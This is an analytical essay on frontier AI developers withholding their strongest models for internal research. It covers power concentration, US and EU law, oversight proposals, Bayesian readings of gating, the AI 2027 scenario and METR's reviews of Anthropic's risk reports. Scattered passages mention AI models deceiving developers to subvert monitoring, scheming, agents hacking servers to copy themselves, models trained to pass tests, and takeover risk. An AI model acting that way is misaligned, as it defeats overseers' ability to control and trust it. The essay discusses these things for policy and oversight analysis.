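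Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody, whether a company or a state, can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that prospect might tempt its rivals to strike first. A government that automated its main functions would also need less cooperation from its own officials. So although giving the state control of a company's strongest system would reduce the company's power, it would also remove a check on the state.

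There are several reasons why this might not happen. Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so generally, and that new technologies would still need experiments and supply chains. Rivals might also acquire the same abilities, which is the strongest reason at present. But if progress became ten times as fast, the four-month lag of today's open-weight models would amount to more than three years of progress at the current pace.

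A company needs a large lead to gain this kind of power, but loss of control could happen just as easily at the third-best developer. The claim that outsiders would notice nothing is also uncertain. If research needed more computing power, the company would have to buy or rent more chips, or take them from its customers, and people would probably notice.

Stix and colleagues distinguish between three levels of access within a company: all staff, selected teams and a handful of leaders. Narrower access makes leaks and casual misuse less likely, but it also leaves fewer people who could notice an abuse and report it. Restricting a system to the company's leaders therefore protects it best from rivals but makes abuse by those leaders hardest to catch.

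### Jeremy Howard's opposite remedies

Jeremy Howard's rule would stop the leading developer from using its own best model for frontier research. He meant it for people who want a slowdown. In the thread that Willison reproduces, Howard says his own preference with recursive self-improvement is to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible".

Spreading the ability widely would do the most to prevent one company from gaining too much power. It would also end the head start that gating gives defenders, and if the developer published the weights, nobody could reverse the decision. A compromise would be to share the ability to do AI research while still restricting dangerous abilities. For Fable 5, that would mean keeping the limits on biology and hacking but dropping the limit on frontier development. But buyers could then use the model to build another one with the dangerous abilities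 and weaker safeguards, which is one of Anthropic's stated reasons for the limit.

Howard's rule for the leading developer would be hard to apply. Someone would have to decide which model ranks first, and a company could avoid ranking first by withholding its best model from testing. The rule could then encourage the secrecy it was supposed to prevent. Taken literally, it would also stop the leader from using its best model for safety research on frontier systems. To enforce the rule, outsiders would need to see what staff do with the model, which they generally can't do today.

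### What the law requires when a system stays inside

Most duties in AI law begin when a company offers a model to someone else, but the main laws in California, New York and the European Union also cover some internal use.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2025 for general-purpose models |
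| Coverage of internal use | Explicit, with stricter review for "extensive" use | The same | Probable, through the act's wording on "own use" |
| Regular information for officials | Confidential risk summary every three months | The same, unless the state agrees to another schedule | Mainly a high-level description of safety procedures |
| Usual deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Varies; the duty also covers unreleased models |

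The two American laws are nearly identical on internal use, as Kwon and Casper explain. Both require a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also review its risk assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can claim for a long time that it is still developing a model, even if its researchers rely on that model every day.

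Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a third state law, Illinois' SB 315, starts in 2027. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), large developers can already register under New York's law, and on November 17 the attorney general announced a dedicated unit to enforce it.

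The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* places its strictest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that never releases a model never has to publish a transparency report on it. Registration requires the developer's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't require a list of the models the developer runs internally, though the state office can ask for further information.

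The act's definition of a critical safety incident fits the scheming scenario well. It includes cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A company can report such an incident only if it notices the deception. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a company wouldn't have to report the theft alone as an incident, even if the thief took its best unreleased system.

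The act mostly doesn't cover concentrated power. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a single incident that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Slowly gaining influence over an industry or a government doesn't meet that definition, and neither does doubling the pace of AI research. The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, which is about 24 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace.

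The EU AI Act applies to a system that a company puts into service "for own use" in the EU. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that speeding up commercial AI development doesn't qualify. The rules for general-purpose models are harder to apply to internal models because they take effect when a company places a model on the market. An explanatory passage treats a model as placed on the market once it is part of a system in service, which would probably include an internal research agent. Kwon and Casper call important boundaries of the act untested. A company whose staff used a model only in the United States could also argue that its own use wasn't in the EU.

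The EU's code of practice describes how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Signatories must assess serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But they must give regulators a detailed report on the model's abilities and test results only when they place it on the market. They also have considerable freedom to decide which changes require a new assessment.

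That freedom matters because internal models can change constantly. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, even though the company judged each change too small to report. American officials would get a summary at the next deadline, but not the underlying test data, and they have no independent way to check the summary. Even a right to demand documents helps little if officials don't know which systems exist. SB 53 protects certain employees who report safety risks, but the RAISE Act does not.

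The laws might encourage gating, since they require a public report for a release but only a confidential one for internal use. For now, this difference is probably too small to affect a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars a month, especially because leading developers already publish system cards. Much stricter rules that applied only to releases could affect that decision.

Some federal proposals have the same weakness. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in 2025, would require developers to provide code, training data and weights on request. But its ban on deployment without compliance would apply only when a system left the company. Anthropic's leaked draft bill of October 2026 might go further in one respect. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model's "release or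 use", though only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Such a risk would be hard to prove if no outsider had examined the model. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has said it will revise its proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

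### How four proposals would affect gating

Better reporting would leave gating in place but make it less secret. Chan and colleagues suggest that developers give governments and independent auditors standard figures on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how research spending is divided among people, experiments and AI agents. Economists have had to guess at much of this when estimating whether progress could become self-sustaining. A company could keep its lead so long as the recipients kept its figures confidential. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange safety reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. A warning sent to one state would then reach others, though every additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

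A company that keeps a system inside can let staff start using it sooner and with less testing than customers would expect. Mandatory evaluation before internal use would remove that advantage. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test specifically for scheming, with one internal team to monitor the system and a board to oversee decisions about its use. Chan and colleagues suggest independent evaluators, or auditors who work inside the company, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants. Outside evaluators would be more credible, because an internal board might face pressure to approve a system that the company's research depends on.

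If each evaluation took two weeks, a company with a new model every three months would lose about 15% of the time before its next model, and a company with a new model every four weeks would lose half. The rule would therefore slow a company most when its progress was fastest, which is when a delay would be most useful for safety and the company would be most tempted to avoid it. Kwon and Casper suggest that new abilities or uses could trigger an assessment, so that a company couldn't avoid one by changing a model gradually. They also warn that companies might train models to pass the tests.

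Requiring developers to give rivals access to internal models would be a much stronger measure. A developer that had to share its best system immediately would gain no advantage over those rivals by withholding it from the public. This would reduce the developer's power, but dangerous abilities would spread faster, and companies would have less reason to pay for research that competitors could use at once. Giving access to independent safety researchers and government evaluators instead would restore some outside scrutiny and speed up rivals much less.

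The fourth proposal is a joint slowdown that each developer can verify. Anthropic says it expects that it would slow or temporarily pause frontier development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. An agreement would have to include well-resourced companies in several countries and specify what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. Anthropic argues that a company could pause alone right away, but that this would mostly change which company was in front.

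The offer requires little of Anthropic today because nobody can yet carry out the checks it depends on, and Anthropic has stated it as an expectation, which is weaker than a promise. But Anthropic has said it will work on the missing verification systems, so outsiders can judge the offer partly by whether that work makes progress. Anthropic says that companies can hide training runs far more easily than countries can hide missile silos, and that anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. Countries have taken decades to build the trust and equipment that arms-control agreements need.

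Chan and colleagues propose preparing the tools in advance, including ways to pause particular AI research workloads in data centres. They also warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow every company except a favoured one.

An agreement that covered only public releases would be much easier to verify, but it would encourage gating. Developers could stop selling new models but keep improving them in private, and the public would know less about AI progress. To slow self-improvement, the agreement would have to cover internal research, and inspectors would need to know which systems each company runs and what it uses them for.

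## Is gating a milestone toward an intelligence explosion?

Nobody can infer much from the mere fact that a system is off the market. A treaty that covered only public releases, for example, would lead every company that signed it to keep its best models internal, even if those models couldn't improve themselves at all. Many people still expect gating to mark the approach of an intelligence explosion. They could mean that gating is necessary for an explosion, so none could happen while the best models were on sale; that it is sufficient, so an explosion would always follow; that it is evidence an explosion is near; or that it helps cause one.

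### Explosions without gating, and gating without explosions

An intelligence explosion doesn't require gating. Suppose r is well above 1 and a developer sells every model as soon as it passes its tests, while its own agents use the same model for research. In the growth equation, progress depends on software quality and research effort, not on who else has access, so the developer's progress accelerates just as it would if it kept the model to itself. Rivals accelerate too, and the developer has sales revenue to spend on chips. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed during a year in which the company put Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on general sale.

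But an explosion would make a gap between internal and public models hard to avoid. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, the ninth doubling of software quality takes about two weeks, and later ones take less. If a developer spent six weeks testing a model at that point, its software would be more than ten times better by the time customers got the model. This would be delay rather than gating, because the developer wouldn't have decided to withhold anything, but customers would be just as far behind.

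GPT-2 shows that gating isn't sufficient for an intelligence explosion. OpenAI held back the full model for nine months, though it couldn't do research of any kind. Even a much stronger model could be gated without an explosion. A company where λ is 0.8 and β is 1 would have an excellent reason to withhold a model that can break into any web browser, but each doubling of software quality would still take about 15% longer than the one before. The model's current ability to break into browsers doesn't determine r, which depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

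### Whether gating could help cause an explosion

Gating could speed up research by freeing chips. If Anthropic had ended all sales in the first half of 2026, its algorithms would have improved about 20% faster, according to Greenblatt's formula. In the worked example, progress would then become ten times faster in about 14 months instead of 17. But this would be a one-time speedup that left r unchanged. Progress at a company with r below 1 would start faster but still slow down. A company that ended all sales would also lose the revenue for its next data centre, so the speedup might not last.

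A political mechanism seems more plausible to me than the one involving chips, though nobody has measured either. A government might restrict automated research if it knew how fast that research was going, so a developer that kept both its system and its results secret could get through a dangerous period that the government wouldn't otherwise have let it enter. Brinsa argues that when models help build their successors, oversight either happens or doesn't in the time between an internal advance and its disclosure. This mechanism depends on secrecy, because a company that withheld a system but told officials everything about it would leave them free to act.

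Gating can also delay an explosion. It slows rivals, and the leader loses some ideas it would have picked up from their published work. If the companies furthest ahead all had r slightly below 1 and needed more chips to go faster, the revenue lost through gating would keep r below 1 for longer.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The best-known account in which gating comes before an intelligence explosion is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story that imagines month by month how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more readable. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It has two endings and is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. Kokotajlo and colleagues have since explained that 2027 was the single most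 likely year in their forecasts, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain builds its agents mainly to do AI research. It sells Agent-1 in early 2026, after competitors have caught up with its previous product. In January 2027 it has Agent-2 but doesn't release it. The company says the model is too dangerous, and it could hack into servers and copy itself. But the narrator adds that OpenBrain really wants to concentrate on its own research. OpenBrain also keeps Agent-3 internal. In July 2027, after rivals release agents nearly as good as the ones OpenBrain had in January, the company sells a smaller version, Agent-3-mini. By September its newest internal agents are making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

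In this story, withholding results from a research advantage and helps preserve it. The reasoning is that each generation of agents shortens the wait for the next, so a lead of a few months becomes worth more than the sales lost by withholding. This is the third premise of the argument for withholding, applied to a company that expects an intelligence explosion.

| | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
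|---|---|---|
| First withholding of a leading model | January 2027 | April 2026, Mythos Preview |
| Stated reason | Danger, mainly from autonomous hacking | Danger from hacking |
| Unstated reason | To concentrate on internal research | Unknown |
| What the public got next | A smaller version, about half a year later | A comparable model with safeguards, two months after the announcement |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.5 times in early 2026, twice by the end of the year, three times in January 2027 | Roughly twice at Anthropic by October 2026, with wide uncertainty |
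| Nearest rivals | 3 to 9 months behind | OpenAI had a model with a similar jump in cyber ability within weeks |

METR measured overall capability, so the figure for Anthropic's algorithms has to be calculated. If AI alone makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast, and algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, then algorithms are improving about 2.05 times as fast. METR's lower estimate, which uses models from every developer, gives only about 1.5 times, which the scenario placed in early 2026. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario, which fits if overall progress has doubled and AI caused the whole increase.

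In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their own scenario's numbers for 2025 with what had happened and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, more data had raised the figure to around 75%. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The speed-up of AI research was behind it, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had come to think that AI had helped less in early 2025 than they first believed. At 65% of the predicted pace, the scenario's last stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected it slightly later still, because growth in computing power and staff was likely to slow.

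These results make gating a poor measure of how far AI has advanced along the scenario's path. In the scenario, a developer first withholds a model 21 months after the publication date. At 75% of that pace, this would have happened in August 2027. It happened in April 2026, when Anthropic judged that AI was well short of doubling the speed of its research. AI's hacking ability had advanced faster than its other abilities, and this led to the withholding without the research lead that explains it in the scenario.

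Anthropic's Model 2 looks more like Agent-2. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is only 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress. On CoBench, which tests whether models can diagnose the root causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, it scores 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. So Model 2, which Anthropic keeps internal, is more clearly ahead at the company's own technical work than in general ability. Mowshowitz suggests that it may be too specialised for customers or too dangerous to release, or that releasing it might speed up other developers. Anthropic hasn't said that the last of these was its reason.

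### How much a withheld system should change anyone's mind

The probability of an explosion, given that a developer has gated a system, depends on how much more often developers gate when an explosion is near than when it isn't. The calculation below uses Bayes' rule with illustrative numbers.

If the probability that an intelligence explosion is near, say within two years, is 20%, the odds are 1 to 4. If the probability that a developer would gate some system for some reason is 0.8 when an explosion is near and 0.5 when it isn't, news of gating multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. The new odds are 1.6 to 4, so the news raises the probability modestly, from 20% to about 29%.

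Now suppose the developer gates a system specifically to protect the speed of its own research. A company has much less reason to do this in ordinary times, so let the probabilities be 0.5 and 0.05. The odds increase tenfold, to 10 to 4, and the probability rises to about 71%, so the motive is much stronger evidence than the restriction alone.

| What outsiders learn | Probability if an explosion is near | Probability if not | Result, starting from 20% |
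|---|---|---|---|
| A developer gates a system for some reason | 0.8 | 0.5 | 29% |
| No developer gates anything | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% |
| A developer gates a system expressly to protect its research speed | 0.5 | 0.05 | 71% |
| The same, if companies often give this reason for publicity | 0.5 | 0.25 | 33% |

The closest real case to the third row is the limit on using Fable 5 to build frontier models. Anthropic first justified the limit by citing recent models' ability to accelerate their own development, but it also had ordinary competitive and safety reasons. A company nowhere near an intelligence explosion could easily adopt a similar rule. Raising the second probability from 0.05 to 0.2 to allow for this gives a result of 38%.

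Anthropic's motive for the redactions in METR's report is clearer, since the company said that the information could accelerate other developers. METR adds that some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic asked it to remove. However, the redactions withhold knowledge rather than an AI system, and companies have long kept trade secrets.

The redactions, the Fable 5 limit and Anthropic's silence about the research behind Mythos Preview all come from one company with one attitude to competitors, so it would be a mistake to treat them as three independent signs. If each were counted as ten times as likely when an explosion is near, multiplying them together would turn a 20% probability into more than 99%. Gating also loses most of its value as evidence once someone has measured the pace of research directly, because a developer whose models double its research speed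 has the same reason to protect them today whether that speed is about to rise further or level off.

Gating is still evidence about the developer's expectations. A month of lead is worth far more to a company that expects an intelligence explosion, so a company that gives up large sales to protect its lead probably expects one. Its researchers know things that outsiders don't, but they can be wrong, and a whole company can share the mistake.

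### Publicity and secrecy

Gating is a less reliable sign of progress toward an intelligence explosion because developers might mislead outsiders about it. Outsiders may overestimate progress if a company seeking attention exaggerates the power of what it withholds, or underestimate it if a company protects its research by not disclosing that it is withholding anything.

Scientific American reports suspicions that claims about AI self-improvement are exaggerated. Anthropic published its warning about self-improvement on June 4, 2026, days after it confidentially filed to sell shares and soon after a funding round that valued it at close to $1 trillion. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, wrote that the big AI companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, didn't think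 Anthropic's proposal for a coordinated slowdown was genuine. He saw the growing share of code written by AI as a sign that the technology was helpful, not that it had made "a great leap".

The timing is a good reason to discount what Anthropic says about itself, but a weaker reason to discount restrictions that lose it revenue. Any company can announce that its model is nearly able to improve itself, but withholding a popular model costs money every month, and a company seeking only publicity would prefer something cheaper. The Mythos Preview restriction was therefore a fairly expensive signal, though cost and a shortage of chips may have made it less of a sacrifice than it looked. The limit on frontier development, the only restriction Anthropic linked to self-improvement, was very cheap, so it is the one Anthropic could most easily have adopted for show. However, Anthropic left it out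 of the launch announcement, which is evidence against a publicity motive.

Secrecy mainly affects what people can conclude when they see no admission. Suppose that developers who gate to protect research admit it only one time in five, whether or not an explosion is near. An admission is just as informative as it would be without secrecy, because it becomes one-fifth as likely in either case. But seeing no admission now lowers the probability of an explosion only from 20% to about 19%, whereas without secrecy it would lower it to 12%.

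Outsiders also learn about gating late. Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of any restriction, and outsiders learned of Model 2 only because Anthropic publishes regular risk reports. Until such disclosures, release dates are ambiguous evidence. In spring 2026, the writer Todd noted in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Opus 4.6 had come out less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos two months after that. He thought an acceleration led by Anthropic might be starting, but that it was too early to tell.

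### Doubts about self-improvement itself

Some critics question whether there is an approaching intelligence explosion for gating to signal. Salvaggio points out that the tests behind METR's estimate have answers that software can check, and that developers train their models on this kind of task. Success on these tests may not carry over to the other abilities a self-improving system would need. METR accepts the first point, since it limits its finding to well-specified tasks.

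Salvaggio's second argument is that a company's agents are copies of the same model, so they tend to settle on the same ideas. He compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone placed next to its own speaker. In the growth model, this would mean a low λ, because the thousandth copy would mostly repeat the work of the others. If λ were low enough, r would be below 1 even if AI did all the research. This is a serious objection, and pointing to the number of agents a company runs doesn't answer it.

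He also describes an experiment from the summer of 2026. Researchers took questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave them to AI agents without the papers. The agents designed and ran their own experiments, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents built the experiment software well enough, but they made poor use of feedback and continued with approaches that had plainly failed.

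This is good evidence against full recursive self-improvement by the models of that summer. It is weaker evidence against acceleration, because a person who can recognise a failed approach can stop the agent and redirect it. METR's reviewers made the same point in an earlier argument with Anthropic, saying that progress could still become enormously faster if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people chose the direction. The experiment's findings also go out of date quickly. By November, OpenAI's staff were crediting its coding agent with help on key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra, though a company's account of its own product is weaker evidence than a blind comparison.

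So the critics have a better case against the claim that models will soon run research alone than against the claim that models are already speeding it up. Their doubts are one reason to start the Bayesian calculation from a low prior. Someone who starts at 5% instead of 20% ends at about 8% after learning of gating in general, or about 34% after learning of gating to protect research.

### The companies' own milestones

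Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each defined levels of research automation at which they promise extra precautions. These thresholds are alternatives to gating as milestones toward an intelligence explosion, and they at least concern the right thing, research automation. Cotra describes Anthropic's current threshold, from the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026. The table compares it with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both as published in 2025.

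| Company | First threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is, or will be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause | None for pace |
| OpenAI | The model helps as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | A superhuman research agent, or a whole generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
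| Google DeepMind | AI has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost |

The companies measure different things. Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's first one concern the pace of progress. Google DeepMind's can be met only after progress has sped up, while Anthropic's can also be met by a doubling that the company expects but hasn't yet seen. OpenAI's first threshold concerns help to staff, which may arrive earlier but is much harder to measure. OpenAI's staff survey implied a gain of about 1.7 times. Giving everybody an assistant would double the headcount, so by that crude comparison OpenAI was a little short of the threshold.

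None of the thresholds tests whether r is above 1. A company could make progress at five times the old speed for several months and then slow down. Anthropic accepts this limitation. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a possible early warning, and the real danger as an effective scale-up of a thousandfold to ten billionfold within a year. If that scale-up came from software alone, it would take 6 to 21 years at the recent rate of tripling every year. Doubling that pace gives a ninefold improvement in a year, so a company could cross the threshold and still be a factor of about a hundred below the bottom of the range.

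Anthropic also has a marker for automation rather than speed. It thinks a model able to replace its whole research staff would score about 85% on CoBench. Model 2 scored 62.8%, well below that. Comparisons between models on this test need some care because Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview could solve reliably, which lowers that model's score. Even so, Mythos Preview scored higher than the newer Mythos 5.

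Crossing a threshold doesn't oblige any of these companies to take a model off the market. OpenAI's framework requires stronger security at the first level and, at the second, a halt to development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to complete four kinds of work by the time it reaches its threshold: ambitious security research, complete logs of critical AI development that AI searches for problems, systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, and better internal attacks on its safeguards. Most of these measures apply inside the company. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), the product of a workshop, likewise sets two thresholds and recommends precautions for developers to take before reaching them. A developer could therefore gate its best model without having passed any research milestone, and could still be selling its best model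 after passing all of them.

Forecasters seem to pay more attention to research than to releases. On April 2, 2026, five days before Anthropic announced that it would withhold Mythos Preview, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that they had shortened their forecasts. Kokotajlo moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. He attributed the change to the rapid improvement of coding agents. A larger wave of revisions followed METR's report in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, describes new forecasts from the same group and from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a risk of AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. These forecasters responded to a change in measured speed, and would have done so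 whether or not the fastest models were on sale.

### METR's review of the February risk report

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a company has crossed it. METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether it has done so. The first review covered the February 2026 risk report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

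METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains why the survey couldn't support that conclusion. The crucial question was whether, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 people could have put the chance at 45% and the result would have looked the same. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

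Five respondents at first gave a higher answer than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly. METR had no evidence that Anthropic put strong pressure on anyone, but following up only with people who gave alarming answers can only reduce the number of such answers. METR also thought the wording might nudge people towards low answers. For example, the heading above the main question referred to abilities that an entry-level researcher would have and that "we don't expect to see" in the model within three months.

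Anthropic tried to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research, but a model can speed research up dramatically long before it can do that. No survey could close this gap in the argument. The threshold in Anthropic's July policy does cover such a speedup, because it refers to the pace of progress rather than the replacement of staff.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model was automating a dangerous field of science. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. A model like Model 2 has no such record of public use. When a developer gates its strongest research system, outsiders lose one of the main ways to check whether it has reached the relevant milestone.

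### The dispute over a "factor of 2"

METR published the second review on November 5, 2026, together with its assessment of the pace of research. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had updated the threshold for AI research and covered the models that existed on July 15, with sections on unreleased models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

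Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2", which was true of its private central estimate but left out that the estimate was only just below two. According to Brinsa, METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because one of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

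Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details could show other labs how to go faster. METR reported this reasoning without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

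By then Anthropic had moved closer to METR's position. It wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Her view depends partly on how one applies the policy's two conditions. By METR's central estimate, progress has become 1.9 times as fast, but AI alone would make it only about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic is still short of the threshold if AI alone has to double the pace of progress. But if total progress has to double and AI only has to be a plausible cause, 1.9 is close enough that Anthropic has probably reached the threshold or soon will. The policy as Cotra describes it fits the second reading better.

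Anthropic had conflicting incentives. A company about to sell shares may want investors to think that self-improvement is close, but if it has also promised to finish difficult security work by the time it reaches a certain threshold, it has a reason to place itself just below that threshold. Mowshowitz judged in August that Anthropic wasn't close to completing all four kinds of work. He expects any leading developer that technically crosses a threshold without obvious harm to change the threshold or find a way around it. He thinks companies should honour their thresholds even when crossing them does no obvious harm.
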